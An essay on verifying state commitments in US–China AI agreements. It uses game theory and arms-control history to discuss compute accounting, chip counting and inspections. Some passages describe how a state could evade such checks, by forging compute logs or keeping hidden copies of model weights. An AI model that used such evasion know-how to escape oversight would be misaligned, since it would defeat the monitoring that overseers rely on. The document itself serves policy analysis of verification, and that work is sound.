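# Verifiable claims as a basis for trust between states in AI agreements

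## What a verifiable claim is and why states want one

In an agreement between states about artificial intelligence (AI), a verifiable claim is a statement precise enough for another party to test using evidence that does not depend on the speaker's word. The idea comes from work on the promises of AI companies. More recently, researchers have applied it to governments that might agree to limit or disclose their AI work but have little reason to believe each other.

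Suppose two rival states agree not to train AI models above a certain size, and the first state's president assures the second's that no such training is going on. She may be sincere, and the second state can weigh her record and interests, but it has nothing to check. Now suppose the first state instead hands over a list of its large data centres, the number of chips in each, and a log of every large job those chips ran in the past three months, along with a short code that would reveal any later change to the log. The second state can compare the list with satellite pictures, send people to count the chips in a building it chooses, and rerun a sample of the logged jobs to see whether the results match. The record could still be false, but a forger would have to make it pass all of these checks.

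*AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) calls the state that shows its compliance the Prover and the one that checks the Verifier. An international body can also act as Verifier. In a mutual agreement each state has both roles, so it will have to accept at home any check that it demands of its rival.

Verification assesses whether a party is complying with an agreement and produces a finding. Enforcement is the response to a violation, such as a protest, sanctions or withdrawal from the agreement. A state that learns in time that its rival is cheating can stop restraining itself without going to a court. People who say verification is pointless because nobody can punish a great power are therefore confusing it with enforcement.

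### What there is to check

A modern AI model is a very large file of numbers called weights. Training means repeatedly adjusting those numbers until the model performs well, and inference means running the finished model to produce outputs. Both take place on AI chips, processors specialised for this kind of arithmetic, which data centres install by the thousand. One arithmetic operation is a FLOP, and the usual measure of a training run's size is the total number of FLOP it used.

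A hypothetical example shows why this total matters to a Verifier. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations per second, and uses them to train a model for 100 days at 40 per cent of their top speed. The run uses about 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. An outsider who knows only the number of chips and their rated speed cannot calculate that figure, but can calculate an upper limit of about 8.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP for 100 days. If the agreement forbids training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP, this data centre alone could not have broken the rule in that time.

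The ceiling does not cover how the chips are used. The same chips do both training and inference, so a count of them does not show which they were doing, or whether the model was for weather forecasts or weapons. Counting finished models instead would not help, because anyone with access can copy the weights onto a few disks. Chips are bulky and hot and draw a great deal of power, so they are much easier to find than anything they produce.

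### Why unverified restraint fails between rivals

The prisoner's dilemma is game theorists' standard model of the trouble with unchecked promises. In it, the police question two accomplices separately. Each does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if both keep quiet than if both betray.

Two states that have promised to hold back face the same choice. Each can keep its promise or carry on in secret. Carrying on gives a state a lead if its rival holds back, and at least keeps it from falling behind if its rival is secretly carrying on too. So each state has a reason to cheat whatever its rival does, and both end up in a race that neither wanted. Even a government that sincerely prefers mutual restraint can follow this reasoning from its rival's side, conclude that the rival will probably cheat, and start cheating itself as a precaution.

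States deal with each other repeatedly, which can sustain cooperation because a state that cheats today may face retaliation tomorrow. But states can retaliate only against cheating they detect. Suppose, for illustration, that mutual restraint is worth 3 to each state, an open race 1, and a secret lead 5. If a Verifier catches one state cheating, the other drops its own restraint and both fall back to the race. With a chance *p* of being caught, cheating is worth 5 × (1 − *p*) + 1 × *p* on average, or 5 − 4*p*, which is less than 3 when *p* exceeds one half. In this example, a checking system that catches more than half of all violations makes compliance the better choice, even for a purely self-interested government.

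If the agreement covers something more valuable, so that the secret lead is worth 9 instead of 5, then by the same calculation the chance of detection must be above three quarters for the agreement to hold. Better detection therefore makes more agreements possible. With no detection, neither agreement can hold. At 60 per cent, only the less ambitious one can, and at 80 per cent both can.

The timing of detection also matters. The calculation assumes that a state caught cheating loses what it gained, but a trained model still exists after it is discovered. Detecting a forbidden training run halfway through is therefore far more useful than detecting it a month after it has finished.

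The argument also assumes that both sides prefer mutual restraint to racing, which may not be true. A state that expects to win prefers to race, and better evidence about its rival will not change that. After his September 2026 summit with Xi Jinping, Donald Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and led China "by at least a year" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). If that is his settled view, the first obstacle to an agreement is that the United States does not want to stop, which verification cannot fix.

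Trump added that he was "not looking to open it up", a separate objection to the disclosure that checking requires. Harack notes that states fear exposing weak points in their industrial and military systems to rivals, while companies fear losing the insights that keep them ahead. A check makes agreement less likely if the secrets a state would reveal matter more to it than the assurance it would gain. Much of the technical work on verification is an attempt to reduce disclosure by letting a computer test private data and report only the result.

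War on the Rocks (2026) gives three reasons to be sceptical of arms control for AI. Cheating is hard to detect because AI is a general-purpose technology with civilian and military uses. States do not want to disclose what they can do. Great powers are also reluctant to accept any constraint because nobody knows how large the future military advantage will be. Better verification could ease the first two problems. It does little for the third, although a state unsure about the future may find it easier to sign a limit if it knows it would learn promptly of the other side's breakout.

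In Harack's examples, a state might want to verify that a rival is not turning civilian AI resources to military use, or that it is not building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Companies have a commercial motive for verification too. They fear that an AI disaster anywhere could damage the whole industry, as nuclear accidents damaged the nuclear industry, but they will accept costly safety rules only if their competitors cannot secretly ignore them.

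### A leader's word, an institution's procedure, and evidence an opponent can test

Trust between states can be based on different things, and the most familiar is a person's word. Summits depend on it. It has some value, because a leader caught lying suffers for it in later dealings, but it is fragile.

One reason states want verifiable claims is that the leaders who make commitments leave office. In 2024 the United States and China agreed on the need to keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Joe Biden, the American president who made that commitment, left office within months, so anyone who wants to know how firmly the United States still holds to it has to ask someone other than him.

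Leaders also depend on what others tell them. No president has inspected every data centre in the country, and a ministry, army or company with a secret project has good reason to hide it from the president. An assurance given to a rival state can then be sincere but false. Good judges of character could not solve this problem, because even a perfect lie detector would only establish what the president believes.

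An institution's procedures are a sturdier basis for trust because they outlast the people who set them up. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage et al., 2020) points out that people board aeroplanes because they rely on the technologies, norms, laws and institutions behind airline safety, rather than on manufacturers' publicity. The report acknowledges, referring to recent crashes, that these safeguards also fail. Between rival states, national procedures have a further weakness, because a national regulator answers to the government whose honesty is in question. Joint procedures avoid that problem but last only as long as the parties take part. In 2023, for example, Russia announced that it would stop sharing information about its armed forces under the Vienna Document, a European agreement on military transparency.

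Evidence that an opponent can test depends less on anyone's honesty. The useful standard is whether it would persuade someone who assumes the speaker is lying. A signed statement from the director of a data centre would fail that standard, but a log might meet it if it matched the building's power consumption, the number of chips inside and the results of jobs that the Verifier has rerun on its own machines, because a liar would have to make every piece agree with the others.

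States with such evidence still need other kinds of trust. Someone has to make the declaration, inspectors need rules about where they may go, and the instruments have to work as their makers claim. How much states must take on trust depends on the design of the verification system. But the evidence does not change when a new president takes office or when a president turns out to have been misinformed.

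### From developers' promises to agreements between states

The 2020 report by Brundage and colleagues grew partly out of an April 2019 workshop. It started from the complaint that the many ethics principles AI developers had published were not binding and often left unclear what actions followed from them. Outsiders also had no good way to tell whether a company kept to its principles. The report proposed moving from principles to verifiable claims, which it defines as "falsifiable statements for which evidence and arguments can be brought to bear" on how likely they are to be true.

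Likelihood is an important part of that definition. In computer science, formal verification means mathematically proving that a technical statement holds, given certain assumptions. Brundage and colleagues use a looser sense, in which evidence can make a claim more or less probable, since most claims about AI development will never be certain. Similarly, they say that one party trusts another's claims when evidence about the claims' accuracy has given it confidence in them.

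The report groups the ways to produce such evidence into three types. Institutional mechanisms include third-party audits and the sharing of incident reports. Software mechanisms include audit trails, which record the steps taken to build a system. Hardware mechanisms include security features in chips and precise measurement of the computing power a project used. Most of the claims the report considers are about safety, security, fairness and privacy, and users, regulators, academics and competitors would check them. One of its sample questions is whether a developer can verify that its competitors will follow best practice "rather than cut corners to gain an advantage". Companies here face the same prisoner's dilemma as states, and the report has an appendix on arms control.

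*Toward Trustworthy AI Development: Mechanisms for Supporting Verifiable Claims* acknowledges that some important claims cannot be verified. It adds that being able to verify the rest would not be enough to ensure responsible development, since governments and standards bodies would still have to give developers the right incentives.

Reports published between 2024 and 2026 applied the approach to relations between states. One of them was *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack et al., 2025), which Harack builds on in a 2026 essay. He notes that nobody needs special instruments to find out whether a child has brushed their teeth, whereas information about a nuclear-armed state may be incomplete, sensitive and deliberately obscured. He argues that AI is much closer to the nuclear case.

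When the Prover is a company, its government can demand its documents and punish it for lying, but no authority can do this to the United States or China. A state also has a much greater capacity to cheat. Harack thinks that confidential computing, a set of commercially available chip features that keep data hidden while a program runs on it, is probably good enough for checking ordinary commercial models. He would not rely on it against a determined effort by a leading cyber power, because its designers did not have such an opponent in mind. For that he proposes a more secure arrangement, including a data centre that both sides oversee, and he expects a complete system to take a few years of research, engineering and policymaking. Harack is an advocate for the idea, and nobody has yet built the system he describes for great powers.

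### Where Washington and Beijing stand

The US and Chinese governments have talked about AI on and off since May 2024, when their officials met in Geneva for what the Chinese government called the first meeting of an intergovernmental dialogue. After Trump visited China in May 2026, China's foreign ministry announced that the two presidents had agreed to hold government talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

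During Xi's return visit to Washington in September, the United States and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares the official texts. The White House called the dialogue the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI in general, and said the next exchange would take place "by November 2026". The Chinese State Council called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and said the next exchange would be "in November 2026". Both said its purpose was to exchange views on risks and benefits.

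The US and Chinese leaders differed in tone. Before the summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China took the same position, while Xi said at the White House that the technology must always remain under human control. Arab News' *US, China to set up ‘communication channel’ for AI incidents* quotes both. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, had presented the incident channel as a move "from opaque to more transparency".

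In a 10 November speech covered by The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said he expected the dialogue to include exchanges of best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, as well as a direct channel for serious incidents. He did not say whether that channel was working yet.

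According to War on the Rocks, these arrangements have no verification or enforcement mechanisms, so they give neither side a way to check the other. It classes them as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that help rivals avoid a war by misunderstanding, like the Moscow–Washington hotline of 1963. Some analysts think the talks should go no further than this. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) call for a modest exchange of technical practice on shared dangers such as cyberattacks and weapons-related misuse, and would exclude export controls and access to American models from the talks. Their position is compatible with verification later, since two states that have compared their methods of testing models will find it easier to agree on what a test result means.

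The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The Chinese account is less specific. According to Xinhua, as relayed by Rediff (2026), Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control. The Czech news site Centrum.cz noted in *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* that the Chinese foreign ministry's readout mentioned no specific limits on military systems.

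VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks included the understanding. TechRadar's *US government says Trump and Xi both believe humans should always be involved in military AI decisions* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The two governments have also yet to settle what counts as a major operation or as human involvement. For now, the only public evidence that the pledge exists in the form Bessent described is his own account, so the agreement rests almost entirely on personal word.

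The three-way declaration that Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin issued in Shenzhen does not help, because it contained no plans for arms-control talks and Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply with it (*Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, The Korea Times, 2026).

Trump and Xi expect to meet once more this year, at the G20 summit in Florida on 14 and 15 December. Reports from early December contained nothing new on AI. *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that US and Chinese military officials held talks in November on crisis communications and on avoiding unsafe encounters at sea and in the air.

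## How arms-control treaties were verified and what they left to trust

Trump and Xi's understanding in Shenzhen about humans and military decisions has no published text and no checking procedure. The United States and the Soviet Union started in a similar position with nuclear weapons. Over the following decades, they and other states built several working verification systems, which researchers now study for lessons about AI. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song et al., 2026), for example, draws on past cooperation to examine what the United States and China could check today. Each of the older systems checked something narrower than what governments feared, and states relied on their own intelligence services or on trust for the rest.

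### The 1963 test-ban talks

Aircraft can collect the radioactive debris of an open-air nuclear explosion far from the test site. An underground explosion mostly produces a tremor, and in the early 1960s seismologists could not always tell this from an earthquake. A rival state could therefore only partly check from a distance whether a state had kept a promise to stop all testing.

The American remedy was to send inspectors to suspicious sites, and the two governments argued about how often. By early 1963 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had proposed three on-site inspections a year, while Washington was asking for seven, according to War on the Rocks. The governments also disagreed about inspection procedures and treaty language. Both numbers were political judgments of how much doubt a government should accept, rather than figures from technical experts, and Moscow also had to consider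 that inspectors might spy.

A hypothetical example shows how the difference between three and seven inspections mattered. Suppose seismographs record 50 ambiguous tremors in a year and one of them is a secret test. Inspectors who choose sites at random have a 14 per cent chance of visiting the right one with seven visits and a 6 per cent chance with three. Now suppose better instruments cut the list of ambiguous tremors to ten. Three visits then give a 30 per cent chance, so in this example better instruments improve detection more than four extra visits do.

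Talks on a complete ban on nuclear tests failed. The treaty that the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed in 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but not underground. It gave no country a right of inspection, because each side could watch for violations with its own instruments. The negotiators had solved the verification problem by narrowing the ban, and both superpowers kept testing underground. They did not measure explosions together at each other's test sites until the Joint Verification Experiment in 1988.

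### Counting silos from orbit

In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles. Both had reconnaissance satellites by then, but the talks failed. Vaynman and Volpe, in *Dual Use Deception*, a 2023 study of how technology affects arms control, attribute much of the failure to the similarity between military missiles and space rockets. A 1962 American intelligence estimate had identified the main Soviet space facilities and reported that the space and missile programmes used the same boosters and launch sites. The Americans asked to inspect both space and missile facilities, and the Soviets refused.

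By the early 1970s, space rockets and intercontinental missiles had become more distinct. Space rockets had grown larger to lift heavier loads, still burned liquid fuel, and took off from well-known sites with extensive equipment around them. The Soviet Union was putting its intercontinental missiles in hardened underground silos. American analysts could now tell the two apart, and Washington stopped demanding inspections. Vaynman and Volpe argue that improvements in the satellites themselves contributed little to this ability.

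The first agreements from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), reached in 1972, limited missile defences and froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles, meaning silos on land and tubes in submarines. Each state checked the other's compliance on its own, using national technical means, the treaty term for its satellites, radars and listening posts. The agreements prohibited each state from interfering with the other's national technical means or impeding them through deliberate concealment. A state could not lawfully blind the other's satellites or build a roof over its own silos to keep them from being counted.

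Satellite photographs of a missile silo don't show how many warheads the missile inside carries. In the 1970s, the United States and the Soviet Union were fitting single missiles with several warheads that could hit separate targets, so their arsenals grew while the number of launchers stayed the same. SALT II, which they signed in 1979 but the United States never ratified, addressed this with a counting rule. If a state had tested a type of missile with multiple warheads, every launcher for that type counted as having them. The rule would sometimes overcount, but the other side could apply it by watching flight tests, without opening a missile.

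### Inspectors at the factory gate

In the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to eliminate all their ground-launched ballistic and cruise missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Many of these missiles were mobile, which made them harder to count than missiles in silos. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, gives new approaches to verifying missiles part of the credit for making the treaty possible.

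A complete ban also made verification easier, because even one missile after the deadline is a violation. Under a numerical limit, a Verifier who spots a missile has to work out whether it belongs to the permitted number.

Each side declared how many missiles it had and where it kept them. Inspectors compared the declarations with what they found, watched crews burn, crush or blow up nearly 2,700 missiles, and could return to declared sites at short notice. The Soviet plant at Votkinsk had assembled the banned SS-20 missile and still made the SS-25, a permitted intercontinental missile with a similar first stage. American inspectors therefore lived beside the plant and checked every departing vehicle big enough to carry a missile. They had equipment to X-ray missile canisters. Soviet inspectors monitored a rocket-motor plant in Magna, Utah, in the same way.

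Factory-gate monitoring gave the Verifier a continuous record of what left the building but little knowledge of how the work inside was done. It depended on a complete perimeter, since a second exit would have made the record useless.

Officials on both sides worried that inspectors would use their visits to study other weapons and plants. According to Vaynman and Volpe, the treaty addressed this concern by ending inspections after 13 years and leaving later checks to intelligence. Inspectors never had a right to search undeclared sites, so each side had to rely on intelligence or trust to rule out a hidden stock of missiles. From 2014 the United States accused Russia of breaking the treaty with a new cruise missile, which Russia denied. The inspection rights had lapsed in 2001, so there was no agreed way to check on site, and the United States withdrew in 2019.

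### Serial numbers and surprise visits: START and New START

The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I) of 1991 used satellites, inspections and detailed declarations to verify cuts in long-range nuclear forces. New START followed in 2010. According to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026), it allowed each side to deploy up to 1,550 strategic warheads and 700 long-range missiles and heavy bombers. A separate limit of 800 covered launchers and bombers, whether deployed or not.

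The parties exchanged data on their forces twice a year and notified each other of changes in between, such as a missile leaving a base for repair. Every missile and heavy bomber had a unique identifier. These details let inspectors check the declared data as a whole. If they found a missile at one base that the database listed at another, the host had to explain it. A state that wanted to hide an extra missile had to keep its movements consistent with thousands of entries that the other side held.

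The treaty allowed up to 18 inspections a year, of which up to ten could be at bases with deployed weapons. At a missile base, the host stated how many warheads each missile carried, and the inspectors chose one missile to check. The host's crew opened the missile's front section with the warheads covered, and the inspectors counted the covered objects. They could use radiation detectors to confirm that an object the host called non-nuclear was non-nuclear, but they did not establish that every counted warhead was genuine. That would have required an instrument that could confirm a warhead was real without revealing its design to them.

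An annual inspection quota detects large violations much better than small ones. Suppose a state has put extra warheads on one in ten of its missiles, and inspectors check ten missiles a year at random. They have about a 65 per cent chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of finding at least one violation in the first year, and an 88 per cent chance over two years. If only one missile in a hundred has extra warheads, the first-year chance is about 10 per cent. That was tolerable under New START because a handful of extra warheads hardly matters when each side has more than a thousand.

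New START did not limit stored warheads or short-range nuclear weapons, and it counted a heavy bomber as one warhead even if the bomber could carry many more. In February 2026, Thomas DiNanno, the American undersecretary of state for arms control, complained that Russia's advantage in short-range weapons put the United States at an "intolerable disadvantage" (Liang, 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*).

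New START's verification system failed before the treaty expired. Inspections stopped during the 2020 pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023 Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation, citing American support for Ukraine. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, Russia stopped carrying out the verification provisions and attending the treaty's consultative commission, but promised to keep to the central limits. The United States responded with countermeasures.

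*The Aftermath*, an analysis from the Federation of American Scientists, quotes an assessment that the deployed-warhead limit may have been slightly exceeded during parts of 2024. When inspections were running, the Verifier could have tested such a suspicion at the bases, but without them it remained unconfirmed.

New START expired on 5 February 2026. Russia had offered to observe its central limits for another year without verification, and the United States never formally replied. Six days after the expiry, Liang reports, Russian foreign minister Sergey Lavrov told parliament that Russia would keep to the limits as long as the United States did. *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?*, an editorial in Arms Control Today, reported in December 2026 that negotiations on a successor had not begun. The Shenzhen declaration promised only a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks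 and preventing proliferation.

The numbers survive for now as a political promise, and neither side has the treaty's data or inspections to check it with.

### Accounting for nuclear material

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. They may still run reactors, enrich uranium and separate plutonium, although the same plants can make fuel for a power station or material for a bomb. In a 1967 remark that Vaynman and Volpe found in the archives, a senior American official wrote that states could often locate nuclear facilities by themselves, but that "what goes on in those facilities is usually impossible to determine without inspection." Much the same is probably true of data centres.

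The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks a state's claim that all the nuclear material it has declared is still in peaceful use. Inspectors take the opening stock, add what has arrived, subtract what has left, and compare the result with what is there. If a plant starts with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 40 and ships 35, it should have 105. If a new measurement finds 104.2, the agency calls the 0.8-kilogram difference "material unaccounted for". Some of the difference may be plutonium stuck in pipes, and some may be measurement error.

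The IAEA decides how much of a discrepancy is worrying by using the significant quantity, the approximate amount of nuclear material from which it cannot rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive. This is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. The agency aims to detect the loss of a significant quantity of separated plutonium within about a month, since a state could turn that material into a weapon quickly.

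Accounting is weakest at large plants. If a factory processes 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1 per cent, the uncertainty is 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. The IAEA therefore adds cameras and seals. A seal shows inspectors on their next visit whether anyone has opened a container, though it does not prevent opening. If the seal is intact, they need not measure the contents again.

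An account can also expose a false declaration. In 1992 the IAEA analysed samples from North Korea and concluded that the country had separated plutonium more often than it had declared. The agency asked to see two further sites. North Korea refused and in March 1993 announced that it would leave the NPT. Verification had worked, and the remaining problem was how to enforce the treaty.

Before the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq evaded detection differently, by running a secret enrichment programme with undeclared material while inspectors visited the material it had declared. The IAEA's member states responded in 1997 with a model Additional Protocol. States that adopt it declare much more of their nuclear industry, admit inspectors to more places at short notice, and let them take environmental samples, which can pick up traces of enriched uranium that have settled far from the equipment. The IAEA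 also uses satellite imagery to check states' reports and plan inspections (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024, *Verification methods for international AI agreements*). Inspectors can now search for undeclared activity much more effectively, but they cannot prove that a country has no hidden plant.

States accepted this intrusion partly because inspecting nuclear plants reveals little about anything else. In 1967 West German officials feared that Soviet inspectors would spy on their nuclear industry, but Vaynman and Volpe found no mention of wider military secrets in the German complaints. Bonn also saw that proof it was not building a bomb would give Moscow less reason to attack.

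The NPT is in one respect a poor precedent for an AI agreement between the United States and China, because it recognises both as nuclear-weapon states and does not require them to put all their nuclear material under safeguards. The IAEA has carried out its most intrusive routine inspections mostly in countries that renounced nuclear weapons, so those inspections are weaker evidence of what a great power will accept from an equal.

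### Chemical weapons and the inspection nobody demanded

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993, prohibits possession as well as use. Members declare and destroy their stocks, and they also declare industrial plants that handle certain chemicals. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons watched the destruction, and they visit declared plants to check whether the activity there matches the declaration. In 2023 the United States finished destroying the last stockpile that any member had declared.

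The Convention provides for challenge inspections of undeclared sites. Any member can request one anywhere in another member's territory, and the accused state has no right to refuse, though three-quarters of the organisation's executive council can vote to stop a frivolous request. The host can still protect unrelated secrets through what the treaty calls managed access, which lets it remove papers, cover equipment and log off computers as long as it tries to answer the inspectors' concern in some other way. Vaynman and Volpe report that the chemical industry pressed for limits on inspection to protect its trade secrets.

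No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention requested a challenge inspection in the treaty's first 25 years. Requesting one means publicly accusing another government, and an inspection that found nothing would embarrass the accuser and help the accused. Because of these political risks, the right to request an inspection deters violations less than it appears to.

The routine system covered only the chemical weapons that states declared. Russia finished destroying its declared stockpile in 2017. In March 2018, a nerve agent poisoned a former Russian spy and his daughter in Salisbury, England. Laboratories of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons confirmed the British identification of the chemical, and Britain blamed Russia, which denied responsibility. Inspectors had verified the destruction of tens of thousands of tonnes, but this could not show whether Russia had kept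 a small secret stock.

### The convention without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, has no standing body of inspectors and no legally required routine declarations. Compliance is also unusually hard to verify. Members promise not to develop or keep biological agents of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification. A laboratory may therefore keep anthrax to test a vaccine, but the same culture becomes illegal if the purpose changes. A member that suspects a violation can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

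The Soviet Union was one of the three official keepers of the Biological Weapons Convention, yet it enlarged its biological weapons programme after signing. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, an organisation that outwardly produced medicines and vaccines and employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and the government blamed contaminated meat. Western governments had suspicions but no right to investigate, and they learned the scale of the programme mainly from scientists who defected from 1989 onwards. Boris Yeltsin, Russia's president, acknowledged the programme in 1992.

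One of the largest violations in arms-control history went unproven for well over a decade. According to War on the Rocks, negotiations on a verification protocol later failed over commercial confidentiality, defensive research and export controls. The article adds that these disputes were harder because a fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or biological agents.

### Distinguishability and integration

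Vaynman and Volpe try to explain this uneven record by two properties of a technology. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use. It depends on whether the military and civilian versions look different, whether makers develop and deploy them differently, and how quickly an owner can convert one into the other. Integration is how widely armies and the civilian economy use the technology, and it is high for cheap technology with many applications.

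Low distinguishability makes violations harder to detect, so a Verifier needs closer access. High integration makes that access more dangerous, since an inspector who comes to check one thing sees many others. These two effects give four possible situations:

- Long-range missiles after about 1970 were distinguishable and had few uses. States could agree on limits and choose among several ways of checking them.
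- Nuclear technology is hard to distinguish but has few uses. States need intrusive inspections and can usually bear them.
- Warships and combat aircraft are distinguishable but widely used. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 relied entirely on national intelligence, and later agreements on conventional forces restricted where and when inspectors could go.
- Cyber weapons, modern drones and modern biotechnology are hard to distinguish and widely used. Vaynman and Volpe call this the dead zone, where a Verifier needs access that the Prover cannot safely give.

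Their best evidence for the dead zone is the failure to ban anti-satellite weapons, which the superpowers attempted in three rounds of talks between 1978 and 1989. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it, and the Soviets repeatedly asked to include the American Space Shuttle in the ban. The Americans refused but struggled to show that the shuttle was harmless. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that a comprehensive ban was impossible to verify and that the information disclosed through inspections could create an unacceptable risk. Bad relations alone cannot explain the failure, because the two governments signed SALT II in June 1979, while the first round was under way.

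Vaynman and Volpe studied 24 technologies, some in more than one period, for a total of 29 cases. They found that the history strongly supports their theory in 23 of these. This figure should not be read as a success rate, because they judged both the technologies and the outcomes themselves, and a treaty on conventional forces can count under several weapons at once. The theory is more useful for identifying which problem negotiators will face. It does not address whether the negotiators want an agreement at all.

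### AI chips between missiles and biotechnology

Vaynman and Volpe excluded components that cannot be weapons by themselves, so microprocessors are not among the 29 cases. They say most of the excluded technologies would count as indistinguishable and highly integrated, though states also had little to gain from limiting them. They write that controls on AI will face "insurmountable challenges" because signs of military purpose lie inside the code, and AI will be part of so many other systems that states will not open it to inspection. They suggest regulating what states do with such technology instead, but acknowledge that other states would then discover a violation only after the damage was done.

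That forecast concerns AI systems and their code. Under an agreement about computation, inspectors would look at the chips, which are far easier to find, and War on the Rocks adds that they depend on a concentrated supply chain. In those respects a large training cluster resembles a missile field, but its operator can switch it from civilian to military work by loading a different program, which is much faster than converting a missile factory.

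Where AI chips fall on this scale therefore depends on what a state claims about them. "We have no more than 100,000 AI chips at this site" resembles a claim about missiles, while "We use these chips only for peaceful purposes" resembles a claim made under the Biological Weapons Convention. A claim about the size of training runs falls between these and resembles nuclear accounting, except that the other work done on the chips is far more sensitive than the work of a power station.

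A technology can also become easier or harder to verify over time. Rockets became easier to verify when states began to deploy missiles in silos, and spacecraft became harder when they acquired more uses. States could make AI easier to verify by putting large training clusters in buildings that do nothing else. Harack and colleagues list keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites as a best practice. They conclude that states cannot yet verify rules about data-centre computations but probably could after about five years of serious effort. They are much less hopeful about verifying AI in mobile weapons. Their disagreement with Vaynman and Volpe is over whether a Verifier can learn the result of a check without seeing anything else.

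| | Missiles | Fissile material | Pathogens | AI computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countability | Separate objects, which can carry serial numbers | Measurable by weight, with errors that grow at large plants | Poor, since a small sample can grow into a stockpile | Good for chips, fair for operations performed, poor for copies of models |
| Visibility | High for silos, lower for mobile missiles | High for large plants, low for what happens inside | Low, since a weapons laboratory can look like a medical one | High for large data centres, low for the work on the chips |
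| Dual use | Limited, as space rockets now look different | Strong, but confined to a few industries | Strong, across medicine, farming and food | Strong, across most of the economy and the armed forces |
| Speed of change | Years to develop and deploy a new type | Slow for production methods, fast from material to bomb | Fast, with short production times | Very fast, with frequent new chips and better training methods |
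| Secrets exposed | Warhead designs and military routines | Mainly nuclear know-how | Commercial processes and defensive research | Model designs, company methods, military and intelligence work |

### Where the comparison fails

New START set the same limits for Russia and the United States. Each could destroy the other with far fewer warheads than it had, so neither had much to fear from a small error in the count. States have no accepted parity in AI, and War on the Rocks warns that a race that might give the winner a lasting monopoly offers no comparable basis for restraint. If a few months' lead could be decisive, even a small undetected violation might matter, and verification would have to be much better than New START's.

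It is also unclear what equal limits would mean. The same ceiling on training would favour the country with better methods and more experienced researchers, while a general freeze would preserve the leader's advantage. China refuses to join nuclear talks at this stage, saying that the United States and Russia should first cut their much larger arsenals. A state that is behind in AI could object in the same way, and the leader may object too. War on the Rocks therefore considers a more modest bargain, in which each side may continue large training runs if it declares them in advance and accepts monitoring. This would give warning without requiring equality, but it would not appeal to a state that expects to win.

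A limit on training computation would also weaken over time, whereas eight kilograms of plutonium will be as dangerous in ten years as it is now. Better methods let developers build equally capable models with less computation. If the amount needed halves every year, a model that requires 10²⁶ FLOP today will require 1.25 × 10²⁵ FLOP after three years. A state could then train that model well within a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP, and inspectors could report full compliance even though the agreement no longer restricted the models it was meant to restrict.

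Missiles also still exist between inspections, whereas a training run ends, perhaps after a few weeks, and the chips go on to other work. Inspectors who arrive later depend on whatever records someone kept at the time. Continuous monitoring, as at the Votkinsk missile factory, is therefore a better model than an annual quota of visits, although data leaves a data centre far more easily than a missile leaves a factory.

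Governments owned the missiles they agreed to limit, but private companies own many of the AI chips, and some of those chips are in third countries. Inspections of the chemical industry offer some precedent for inspecting private firms. Past treaties offer less guidance for an agreement to give up an existing model. INF inspectors could watch a crew destroy a missile and take it off the list, but a state that deletes a model's weights in front of inspectors may have another copy.

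## Turning a commitment into a claim that can be checked

New START's inspectors could reach a finding because the treaty gave them numbers to compare with what they saw. If Washington and Moscow had merely promised nuclear restraint, inspectors could have visited the same bases without being able to judge whether either side had kept its promise. Negotiators on AI have to write similarly specific commitments, and engineers are waiting for them to do so. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, Amodo, a hardware firm building a pilot checking system, asks companies and governments to say which claims matter most, because some checking tools work for several rules and others for only one.

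*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* argues that verifiability will also largely determine which rules negotiators consider at all.

### What the text has to settle

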